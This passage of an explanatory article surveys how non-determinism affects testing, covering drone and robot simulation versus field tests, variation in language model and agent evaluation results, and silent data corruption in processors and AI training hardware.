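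This bases the simulation on a real flight, but a matching path doesn't prove that the model is right. For example, a slight error in the obstacle's position could offset an error in the motors' power. The simulated drone would then follow the recorded path, but might behave quite differently from the real one when the tool moves the obstacle. Engineers would need to fly some of the new scenarios to check whether it does.

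*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes a related search that simulates each test several times and favours obstacle layouts where the flight path varies between runs. The autopilot showed more signs of uncertainty in these layouts, so they may be good candidates for field tests, at least when the obstacles are stationary.

When a simulated and a real flight differ, engineers also want to know which part of the simulation is at fault. To find out, they can replace the simulated parts with real ones in stages. *A drone that learns to efficiently find non-uniformly distributed objects* (2025) uses six levels for a weed-finding drone. Level 1 is entirely simulated. Level 2 uses the positions of real weeds, and level 5 adds prior information about the field from an actual flight, although the drone's observations still come from a stored map image. At level 6, the real drone flies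 over the field with its own camera. If performance drops sharply between two levels, the parts that changed are the likely cause. Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio (2025), in *Testing Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, similarly describe ordinary test set-ups as choices about which components to simulate. For example, a set-up may run the real control software on an emulated processor, with a mathematical model in place of the drone's physics.

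Some failures may appear only in field tests, the last stage of testing. *HIFuzz* (2023), which describes a method for testing how people and drones interact, gives race conditions as the main example and recommends repeated field tests even after a drone has passed in simulation.

### Bugs that don't need a real aircraft

Simulation can still find many faults. Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, studied the history of ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot installed in over a million vehicles. They found that most of its bugs were easy to reproduce in simulation, although they had expected most to be difficult.

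They searched 29,081 changes to the code for likely repairs, checked the results by hand and identified 228 bugs in the software for copters, planes and rovers. For each bug, they then worked out what a tester would need to trigger or observe it:

| Condition | Bugs that needed it | Share of 228 |
|---|---|---|
| Particular physical hardware | 10 | 4% |
| Concurrent events | 13 | 6% |
| Environmental factors, such as wind | 22 | 10% |
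| A particular configuration of the software | 81 | 36% |

A bug can appear in more than one row. Even if the first three rows don't overlap, at least 183 of the bugs (80%) needed no special hardware, concurrent events or environmental conditions. Four of the ten hardware bugs affected only lights and sounds, which a more detailed simulator could include.

One typical bug involved arming the copter, which enables its motors. If the operator armed it twice and then disarmed it, it could not be armed again. The bug depends only on the order of four commands, so even a crude simulator would reveal it on the first run. A simulator can also reveal the configuration bugs, but only if testers vary the settings. In one of them, a command to release the parachute started a motor test, and a tester could find this only with the parachute feature switched on.

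Other studies support this. According to Timperley and colleagues, Grottke and others found in 2010 that 61.4% of 520 faults in the software of 14 NASA space missions did not depend on complex conditions such as timing. Sotiropoulos and others found that a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce many of the 33 bugs they studied in outdoor robot navigation. A study of non-robotic software by Cotroneo and others found no link between how complicated a bug's trigger was and how severe its developers considered it, which weakens the argument that the minority of bugs simulation misses are the most dangerous.

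However, the 80% figure is an estimate of what simulation could reveal. Timperley and colleagues classified the bugs mostly by reading the fixes, and demonstrated their testing tool on three of them. They often couldn't tell whether developers had found a bug in simulation or in flight. ArduPilot's developers already ran simulated flights after every change, so a bug that a simulator can reproduce may still get past the tests a team actually runs.

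The sample also contains only bugs that someone noticed and fixed, and Timperley and colleagues acknowledge that simple bugs are easier to report and repair. *A study on software bugs in unmanned aircraft systems* suggests this limitation matters. It examined reported bugs in ArduPilot and another autopilot, PX4, and found that mishandled sensor readings were the leading cause of crashes due to bugs. Its researchers then used simulation to study these sensor bugs further, and found that the projects' records understated how often they occurred and how much harm they did. Because this finding came from simulation, it also supports the case for simulated tests.

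The ArduPilot results are compatible with those from the Donkey Car because the two studies looked at different kinds of failure. If a missing line of code causes the wrong motor test to start, the bug will appear in any simulator that runs the code, but whether a neural network stays on the track in poor light depends on how closely the simulated images resemble real ones. ArduPilot also had a fairly simple control loop, and Timperley and colleagues warn that bugs may be harder to reproduce in systems with more complex designs.

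### Checking one simulator against another

Physical tests are expensive, so some researchers compare several simulators instead. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested the same lane-keeping software in three simulators, on the same 70-metre road with three bends. The car left its lane in Donkey and BeamNG but not in Udacity, so a team using only Udacity would have recorded a pass.

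Sorokin and colleagues developed MultiSim, which runs each test in two or more simulators and prioritizes tests that fail in all of them. They call such failures valid and assume that they indicate real defects in the driving software. On average, 70% of the failures that MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% when the search used a single simulator.

When simulators disagree, at least one of them must differ from the real road in a way that matters. When they agree, a fault peculiar to one simulator is less likely, but they may all have the same fault. Suppose each of three simulators wrongly passes 10% of the tests that would fail on a real road. If their errors were independent, all three would wrongly pass the same test only 0.1% of the time. But if all three ignore the delay in the steering, and this causes half of each simulator's errors, they will all wrongly pass at least 5%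 of those tests. Adding a fourth simulator that also ignores the delay would not reduce this figure.

Giving priority to failures on which simulators agree can also hide real failures. If only one simulator models a skidding tyre correctly, a crash caused by skidding may occur only there, and MultiSim would treat it as invalid. This may be acceptable to a developer with limited time to investigate failures. However, the share of valid failures does not show whether a test that passes in every simulator would also pass on the road, which matters more for a safety argument.

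*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between simulators to save computing time. A low-fidelity simulator may give the driving software a pedestrian's exact position and use a simplified model of the car's motion. A high-fidelity simulator such as CARLA generates laser readings from which the software has to detect the pedestrian, and models the physics in more detail. In the paper's experiments, the low-fidelity simulators ran 1.8 to 4 times as fast.

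A test that fails only in the simple simulator is a false alarm that wastes the tester's time. If a test fails only in the detailed simulator, for example because the software doesn't detect the pedestrian in the laser readings, a tester who used the simple one would miss the failure. SimFusion first runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and trains a classifier to predict when they will agree. It then uses the simple simulator only if the predicted probability of agreement is above a threshold, which its developers can raise to reduce the risk of missed failures.

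Sorokin and colleagues compared SimFusion with several other approaches in more than 27,000 test runs. SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, and needed 31% fewer runs of that simulator. They counted a failure only if the detailed simulator confirmed it, so the result shows that SimFusion is an efficient way to find failures in CARLA or BeamNG. It will miss any cause of real crashes that those simulators omit.

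### Surveys of robotics engineers

Robotics developers have mixed opinions of simulators. Afzal, Katz and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing*, surveyed robotics developers online in November 2019. Of the 151 people who started the survey, 82 completed it, and all 82 had used a simulator. About 85% had used one for testing, and roughly 60% of those had tried to include it in automated tests. But 28 of the 82 had at some point decided against simulation for a project. Of these, 15 cited a lack of realism and 15 cited a lack of time or resources (they could choose several reasons).

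Afzal and colleagues identified ten kinds of difficulty from the written answers. Three affect simulation in general: complexity, missing features and the reality gap. One developer's model, for example, had no tyres, so it simulated cornering incorrectly at higher speeds. Non-determinism is among the difficulties specific to testing. Developers complained that they could not repeat a simulation or recreate a problem seen on a real robot. One wanted the same starting conditions to "produce absolutely identical results". Timing and synchronisation problems appear again among the obstacles to automated testing.

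Developers thus want simulators to be both more precise and more accurate, but these aims can conflict. Several wanted better models of random effects, such as sensor noise, which make runs differ. Fixing the random seed lets a simulator include these effects and still repeat a run, but only if nothing else in the simulator varies. The experiments with CARLA suggest this is difficult to achieve.

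*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025), which has two co-authors at NASA sites, reports a larger survey of developers from several industries. The survey covered how they checked autonomous components, what difficulties they had and what bugs they found. The researchers received 129 responses and analysed 110 in detail. However, the answers date from April to June 2019, before several guidelines for testing autonomous systems were published. The 110 also include people who worked with model-based software engineering, which develops software from formal models, and not necessarily with autonomous systems. The researchers are now repeating the survey to see what has changed.

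*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviews 247 papers on robot testing and lists sensor noise, variation in motors and other actuators, and outside influences as sources of non-determinism. It classifies 43 of the papers as mainly about testing in simulation and only 13 as mainly about testing in the real world. These counts cover published research, and practice may be quite different. According to Afzal and colleagues, earlier studies found that engineers still checked their robots mainly through field testing.

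None of these figures measures how often non-determinism causes robots to fail. Afzal's team recruited respondents through social media, robotics forums and mailing lists at Carnegie Mellon University, and 79% of them had worked in academia, so the sample may not represent companies that build robots for sale. People who had given up on simulators may also have been less likely to answer a survey about them.

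Even an experienced engineer may not know why a robot passed in simulation and failed in the field. The simulator may have used the wrong friction, or the robot may have a race condition that would also occur in one simulated run out of 500. To tell which, the engineer would have to repeat the test many times in simulation and in the field and compare the failure rates, which few teams can do with a physical robot.

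## Experiments on language models and the agents built on them

Few teams can repeat a robot's field test hundreds of times, but a researcher can send the same question to a language model a thousand times in an afternoon. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should always produce the same answer, but in practice the answers often differ.

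### How other people's requests change an answer

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, disputes a common explanation for non-determinism in language models. According to that explanation, the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding. But multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time, and the calculations that produce a token normally don't depend on which core finishes first.

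A language model's answer depends on how many requests the server processes together. Servers group requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, because a GPU works more efficiently that way. Suppose one step of the calculation adds up 1,000 numbers for each request. A large batch has enough requests to keep every core busy, so a single core adds all 1,000 numbers for a request in sequence. In a small batch, this method would leave most cores idle, so the software may split each sum into four parts of 250, give each part to a different core and add the four subtotals. Both methods are valid, but they round at different points, so the totals can differ slightly.

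Differences in rounding matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose the two most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.4101 and 0.4099 in a large batch, and different rounding in a small batch reverses their order, so the software picks the other token. Because the model calculates each token from all the text before it, one changed token can alter the rest of the answer.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary across several GPUs, batch sizes and models. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where another token can be almost as likely. Longer answers are also more likely to contain a near-tie. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, independently of the others, a 10-token answer would stay the same 99% of the time and a 1,000-token answer only 37% of the time.

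### A thousand identical requests

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large openly available model, at temperature 0. It limited each answer to 1,000 tokens and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

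Both versions are correct, so a test oracle that checked the birthplace could pass all 1,000 answers, while one that compared the text with a stored answer would fail most of them. The experiment used only one prompt and one model, so 80 can't be treated as a typical figure, but it shows how much the answers to identical requests can vary.

The company then replaced some of the kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, with batch-invariant versions. These add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, a kernel might split a long sum into blocks of 256, so 1,000 numbers always make three full blocks and one of 232, however many cores are free. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

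The fix made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved kernel for one part of the calculation cut this to 42 seconds, about 1.6 times the standard software's time. The company had not put much effort into speed, so the slowdown may be smaller now.

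LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, added batch-invariant kernels to it later in September 2025. People who run their own servers could then use the fix. Customers of a hosted model depend on the provider to turn it on, and the provider has a reason not to if the same work then takes 1.6 times as long.

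Other users' requests are part of *u*, the unrecorded factors. The server is deterministic given the whole batch, but non-deterministic for a customer who knows about only one request in it. On a private test server that handles one request at a time, the batch size never changes, and a thousand runs may all give the same answer. In service, the batch size varies with traffic, and the model may give answers that never appeared in the test.

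### Scores at temperature 0

Researchers measured the variation in language models' answers before they could explain it. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. On some sets, accuracy differed by 5% to 15% between the best and worst runs.

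How much the results varied between runs depended heavily on the questions. Given 100 college mathematics questions and a few solved examples, GPT-4o answered 88 correctly in at least one of the ten runs but only 44 in all ten. It chose the same option in every run for half of the questions, but its full text was never identical across all ten runs. On questions about whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point, it answered 98.4% of them correctly in all ten runs.

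Atil and colleagues also ran the smallest of the five models on their own GPUs, without the techniques that servers use to handle many requests quickly, and got deterministic results. They could only speculate about what happened inside the hosted models, but this result fits the explanation that Thinking Machines Lab published a year later.

Those five models are now obsolete, and newer ones can give steadier scores. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements. Its success rate stayed close to 96% across three runs, and the paper concludes that non-determinism did not seem to affect overall effectiveness significantly. However, the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

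An average score can be stable even when many individual results vary between runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, on programming scenarios gave an average quality score of 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Of the 32 test points, 15 passed in all five runs, one failed in all five, and the other 16 gave mixed results. The average is good enough for comparing this model with a much weaker one, but a developer who relies on a particular scenario also needs to know whether its results are consistent.

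### When the model can act

An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools, for example to run commands, edit files or open web pages. The program adds the result of each action to the text from which the model calculates its next action. This creates a feedback loop like the one between a car and its simulator, so a small early difference can lead to a completely different series of actions.

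An agent's surroundings also add variation. A web page may have changed since the last run, a search may return different results, or a tool may time out because another program is using it. The model can change too, since a provider may update the software behind a model's name or send requests to different machines.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' results vary between identical runs on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of faults in open-source programs that an agent has to repair. They ran every combination of three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. If a developer runs each version of an agent once, an improvement of two or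 three points might therefore be due to chance.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation in any of the six pairings of model and agent program. It also made one model, DeepSWE-preview, much less capable. With one agent program, that model solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

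Pass rates count all successful attempts equally, so Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, chose a task with a continuous score. The agents had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The score, AUC, is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. The researchers ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each under the same settings.

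Scores from identical runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the average scores of all six pairings lay within 0.0095 of each other. If a team compared two pairings by running each three times, the weaker one would come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. It would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each to tell the agents apart reliably. Retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so very little of this variation came from scoring.

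Differences on a single task can be much larger. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 out of 1 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A third model, Doubao, scored 0.10 in all three runs.

### At least one success, or all of them

How much this variation matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. A programmer who can check an agent's work automatically may run it several times and keep a good result. But if the delivery robot's owner uses an agent to issue refunds for late groceries, each request gets one attempt, and a wrong payment may be hard to reverse.

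Researchers use a different measure for each situation. For *k* attempts at a task, pass@*k* is the probability that at least one succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^*k* = *p*^*k*.

If an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability *p* = 0.9, then over *k* = 8 independent attempts its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@8) is 1 − 0.1^8, or 0.99999999. Its chance of succeeding every time (pass^8) is only 0.9^8, or about 0.43, so it is more likely than not to fail at least once.

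Researchers don't know *p* in an experiment, so they estimate both measures from repeated runs. If *c* of *m* runs succeeded, the estimate of pass^*k* is the share of groups of *k* runs that contain only successes, C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*). The estimate of pass@*k* is the share with at least one success, 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*). For an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%, and the estimate of pass@5 is 100%, because only two runs failed and any five must include a success. Researchers then average these estimates over all the tasks.

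An agent's average success rate is not enough to predict either measure, because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, its average is 0.9, but both pass@8 and pass^8 are 0.9 as well. Bjarnason and colleagues found something between the two extremes. With the other agent program and a temperature of 1.0, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on average:

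| | At least one of five attempts succeeds | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 34.4% success rate | 88% | 0.5% |
| Each task always succeeds or always fails | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Measured | 52.9% | 15.5% |

The two measured figures differ by 37.4 percentage points, so on average, five attempts would include both successes and failures for more than a third of the tasks. The formulas for independent attempts can also mislead when failures share a cause, as with clusters of flaky tests or an outage of the refund agent's payment service.

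### Consistency in fifteen models

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents have become more consistent as they have become more capable. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and ran every task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. One set of tasks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the live web and working with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, with a database and a simulated customer. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

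If an agent succeeds in a share *p̂* of its runs on a task, the study scores its outcome consistency on that task as

(2*p̂* − 1)².

Five successes give a score of 1, and so do five failures, because the measure considers only whether the outcomes are consistent. Four successes in five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. With only five runs, the measure slightly overstates consistency on average. An agent that succeeded at random half of the time would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is zero.

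Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. They tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Overall reliability, a score that also covers robustness and how well a model predicts its own success, improved only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily.

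Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents behave more consistently in a closed simulation with a fixed set of tools. Changes to the live web between runs may also explain the difference, since a simulated airline stays the same. Either way, a developer who tested an agent only in the simulation would probably overestimate its reliability on the web.

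The researchers also made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and in other runs they renamed data fields and changed date formats. Most models coped well with both. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused more trouble, especially on GAIA. The researchers warn that these tests cover only some of the conditions agents meet in use, where companies move databases and replace whole interfaces. They want benchmarks to vary such conditions automatically instead of testing every agent in one fixed environment.

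The study tested only one agent program on each set of tasks, and another program might be more consistent. Users could not set the temperature on models that reason at length before answering, so some of those models' variation came from deliberate random sampling. Models released since the study may also do better.

### Three in ten and six in ten

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a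 newer version of the model had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

The success rate appears to have doubled, from 3 successes in 10 attempts to 6 in 10, but ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for 3 in 10 runs from about 7%, the rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, to about 65%, the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 6 in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%, so any rate between 26% and 65% is compatible with both results.

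Overlapping intervals don't show that the two versions were equally good. If they were, nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time, so these counts alone are weak evidence of an improvement. Other evidence is stronger. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that attack before. The research organisation Epoch AI describes the newer version as much stronger than the older one.

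AISI would need about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. It allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, so the 80 attempts could use up to 8 billion tokens in total.

### What error bars leave out

Random variation can be treated as an ordinary statistical problem. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend repeating each test, reporting an error bar and calculating beforehand how many runs are needed. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, that team's analysis calls for about 9 runs of the 500 tasks to detect a gain of two percentage points and about 36 to detect a gain of one. Running the tests this many times is expensive but possible, and it would prevent many false claims of progress.

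However, an error bar covers only the conditions the test sampled. Suppose the refund agent handles 95% of requests correctly when its tools respond promptly and 60% when they are slow. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts on a quiet system will get a 95% interval of roughly 93.6% to 96.4%. If 30% of real requests arrive when the tools are slow, the true rate is 84.5%, far outside the interval. As with the robot's simulated stopping distance, more runs on the quiet system would not correct the error.

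The flight-delay experiment measured an effect of this kind. The agents worked with flights from 2005 and 2006, and the researchers scored the results on other flights from 2006. With 52 runs, the 95% interval for a pairing's average score was about 0.003 either side. Typical improvements on the 2006 flights were around 0.025, but only a third of the improvement remained when the researchers tested the same programs on flights from 2007. The loss was roughly 0.017, more than five times the interval's margin.

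AISI's result has a similar limitation. Its simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI says it therefore can't be sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system, and it is now adding active defences to its tests.

Tests also tend to miss uncommon requests. Atil and colleagues note that testers concentrate on the most frequent inputs, while in many applications an input's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. If a service receives 10,000 kinds of request in these proportions, the 100 most common kinds make up only 53% of the traffic. A team that tested only those 100 kinds, even a thousand times each, would have no measurements for the other 47% of the traffic.

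Even a well-sampled result can become out of date without any visible change. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of every agent and the name of every model, but the companies hosting the models chose which build to run, and the researchers had no record of it. A customer who measures a hosted model's success rate in March may be using different software under the same name in April, and the March error bar would then apply only to the earlier software.

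## Measurements from computers and software in service

Operators of large computer fleets can count the failures that happen in use. If a type of computer averages one software failure every 50 years, a tester who watches one machine for a year has a 2% chance of seeing one. The owner of 2,000 such machines will see about 40 in the same year. The fleet also does many kinds of work on machines of different ages and temperatures, so it covers far more values of the unrecorded factors *u* than a test laboratory can.

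### Processors that give wrong answers

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. A program that receives 7 instead of 5 usually keeps running, so nobody is alerted as they would be by a crash. Radiation can cause a single error in a healthy chip, whereas a defective core can produce the same error repeatedly, though often only for certain instructions, data or temperatures.

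One possible cause is a signal that arrives late. A 3-gigahertz processor starts a new step every third of a nanosecond, and signals have to cross their circuits in that time. If a slightly defective transistor slows one path through the circuit that adds numbers, most sums still come out right. The result is wrong only when the numbers need a carry along that path, and perhaps only when the chip is hot, because heat usually slows transistors. Wear can slow the path further, so a core may add correctly for a year and then start making errors.

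Google and Meta both described such processors in 2021. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) reported errors that manufacturing tests had not detected and called the cores responsible "mercurial". The errors may come from one component of a core, so a small change to a program can make that program much more or less reliable on the same core.

Neither Google nor Meta published an exact rate of faulty processors. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) quotes Google's estimate as a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines, and Meta's as hundreds of processors in hundreds of thousands of machines. The paper also reports that the errors caused a large data-analysis program at Google to give wrong answers. At Meta, one machine occasionally calculated a file's size as zero, and a database lost files as a result.

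### Alibaba's count

Wang and colleagues measured the rate at Alibaba Cloud, which tested over one million processors in 28 data centres over 32 months. The chip manufacturer supplied 633 test programs that imitate cloud workloads and check the results. Alibaba ran them at three points before a machine went into use and at intervals afterwards:

| When Alibaba tested | Faulty processors found per 10,000 |
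|---|---|
| After delivery from the factory | 0.776 |
| After delivery to the data centre | 0.18 |
| After system reinstallation, before use | 2.306 |
| Regular tests in service | 0.348 |
| Total | 3.61 |

The manufacturer had shipped all of these processors, and it confirmed all the reported faults. The faulty processors counted in the rate of 0.348 per 10,000, or about 35 in a million, had also passed Alibaba's own tests before use, and some had passed several rounds of regular tests.

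The third round of tests found 64% of the faulty processors, using the same test programs as the first two. Some older machines may have missed the earlier rounds, because Alibaba had been installing processors since 2017 and began these tests only in January 2021. The rounds may also have differed in length. But a processor with an intermittent defect can also pass one round and fail the next.

Wang and colleagues studied 27 of the processors in detail and found error rates ranging from 0.01 to hundreds per minute, depending on the processor and the test program. If errors occur at random at an average rate *λ*, a test of length *t* has a probability of 1 − e^(−*λt*) of detecting at least one. Running each of the 633 programs for one minute takes about ten and a half hours. If a defect causes errors in only one of the programs, at a rate of 0.01 per minute, the whole session has about a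 1% chance of detecting it.

Even that calculation assumes a constant error rate, but the rate often depended on temperature. One processor failed a particular test only above 59°C, which was well within its normal temperature range. It idled at about 45°C, and several days of testing below 59°C produced no errors. In six of the 27 processors, the error rate rose exponentially with temperature.

Temperature also explained some puzzling results:

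- One core failed only when other cores were busy, although they did not share the defective component. They shared a cooling device, so the busy cores made the defective one hotter.
- One processor failed test Y only if test X ran first, because X left it hot.
- After an update to the test software, one processor made fewer errors. The tests themselves had not changed, but the new version ran more efficiently and produced less heat.

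A tester who recorded only the program and its inputs could not have explained any of these. Failures also depended on how often a program used the defective instruction. In one processor, seven test programs used such an instruction, but only two failed. In general, failing programs used the defective instruction several orders of magnitude more often than the others.

A test oracle can also miss the errors. In 64-bit floating-point numbers, 99.9% of the errors changed the value by less than 0.02%, so an oracle with a 0.1% tolerance for ordinary rounding would have passed nearly all of them. Errors in 32-bit integers were often larger, with about 40% changing the value by more than 100%.

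The figure of 3.61 per 10,000 is probably too low for Alibaba's own processors, since Wang and colleagues found some defects that the test programs missed, including some that appeared only when several threads competed in complicated ways. The figure is also an average. The rates for nine chip designs ranged from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000, and newer designs were not consistently better. Alibaba also keeps temperature and power as steady as it can, whereas the delivery robot's computer sits in a closed box in the sun. If that computer contains a heat-sensitive defect, it may make errors more often than the same chip would in a data centre.

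### How a defective chip passes its tests

A factory can't test a processor on every input. Two 64-bit numbers have 2^128 possible combinations, and adding them all at a billion additions a second would take about 10^22 years. Manufacturers therefore test a selection of inputs, for a limited time and under limited conditions. Wang and colleagues say that a comprehensive test of a modern processor would be prohibitively expensive.

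Some chips also change after the test. The blog Computer Architecture Today gives three causes of silent corruption: defects present from the start, defects that develop with age, and differences in timing between chips. A better factory test could find the first kind but not the second, because those chips are still sound when they leave the factory.

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report from Google that defective chips of every computing type used in data centres escape manufacturing tests at least ten times as often as industry targets allow. They want faster ways to diagnose chips that malfunction in use, so that engineers can learn why so many escape.

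Operators also look for defects themselves. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022) compares Meta's two methods. One takes a machine out of service for thorough tests, and the other runs short tests alongside the machine's normal work. According to Data Center Knowledge's *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale*, the short tests would find 70% of the fleet's corruptions within 15 days. The rest need the thorough tests, which each machine undergoes about once every six months, so a processor with such a defect could serve customers for months. The 70% can only be a share of the corruptions that one of the two methods eventually finds.

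In one part of Alibaba's fleet, with tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the 633 test programs never detected an error. Dropping them could save time, but a new chip design may have a defect that only one of them would reveal.

### Chips that train AI models

Training a large language model uses so many chips that even rare defects matter. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) notes that a single run occupies tens of thousands of accelerators (chips specialised for this kind of calculation) for weeks. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so a wrong value carries over into all later steps. At Alibaba, 0.348 processors in 10,000 had faults that were caught only in service. If accelerators were faulty at the same rate, a run on 20,000 of them would have a 50% chance of including at least one faulty chip.

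*TrainSDC* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by the team behind Google's Gemini models that silent corruption could affect training every one to two weeks. The estimate was for one very large system and can't be converted into a rate per chip. Meta also encountered silent corruption when it added AMD's MI350X accelerators to a fleet that had used only NVIDIA's. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists it among the new failure modes that appeared at scale, along with two kinds of memory fault. As Meta's engineers resolved these failure modes, the training-failure rate fell to less than half its peak. That rate covers all causes of failed training, so it does not show how common silent corruption was.

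Researchers can study the errors directly if they have access to faulty machines. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compares training runs of the same model on healthy computers and on computers that had failed a cloud operator's tests. A compiler made the calculation deterministic, so any difference in the results had to come from the hardware. The errors were spread unevenly over the training, and their pattern differed from one faulty computer to the next. A short test could therefore run during a period without errors and miss the fault.

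Such machines are hard to obtain, so other researchers simulate the faults. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) did so because training on faulty hardware is rarely feasible. The results depend on how realistic the simulated faults are. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used over three million hours of computing time to simulate defects in a graphics processor's logic gates. Only a minority of the resulting errors changed a single bit, whereas most of the recurring error patterns in Alibaba's ordinary processors changed just one. An experiment that imitates a faulty graphics processor by flipping one random bit may therefore be testing errors that are not typical of one.

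Some corruption may never be counted. Engineers watch a model's training loss, a measure of its prediction error, for signs of trouble. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* warns that a permanent fault in a graphics processor can distort the model without visibly changing the loss, and argues that the most damaging corruption is of this kind.

### Retries at Tandem and faults in space

Field studies of software disagree about whether the bugs that survive testing are mostly repeatable (Bohrbugs) or intermittent.

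Jim Gray worked at Tandem, which made computers designed to keep running when a part failed. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) examined error logs for the spooler, the program that queues print jobs, from several dozen systems. When a spooler process detected a fault, it stopped at once, and a second process took over and retried the operation. Gray counted the bug as a Bohrbug if the second process failed too, which happened for only one of 132 faults. He called the other 131 Heisenbugs, meaning faults that did not recur on retry.

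Gray had expected this result. He argued that design reviews, several stages of testing and then months or years of use remove almost all the bugs in commercial software that cause a failure every time. The remaining bugs cause failures only under unusual conditions, such as full storage, a lost interrupt or a race between processes, and the condition has usually gone by the time of the retry.

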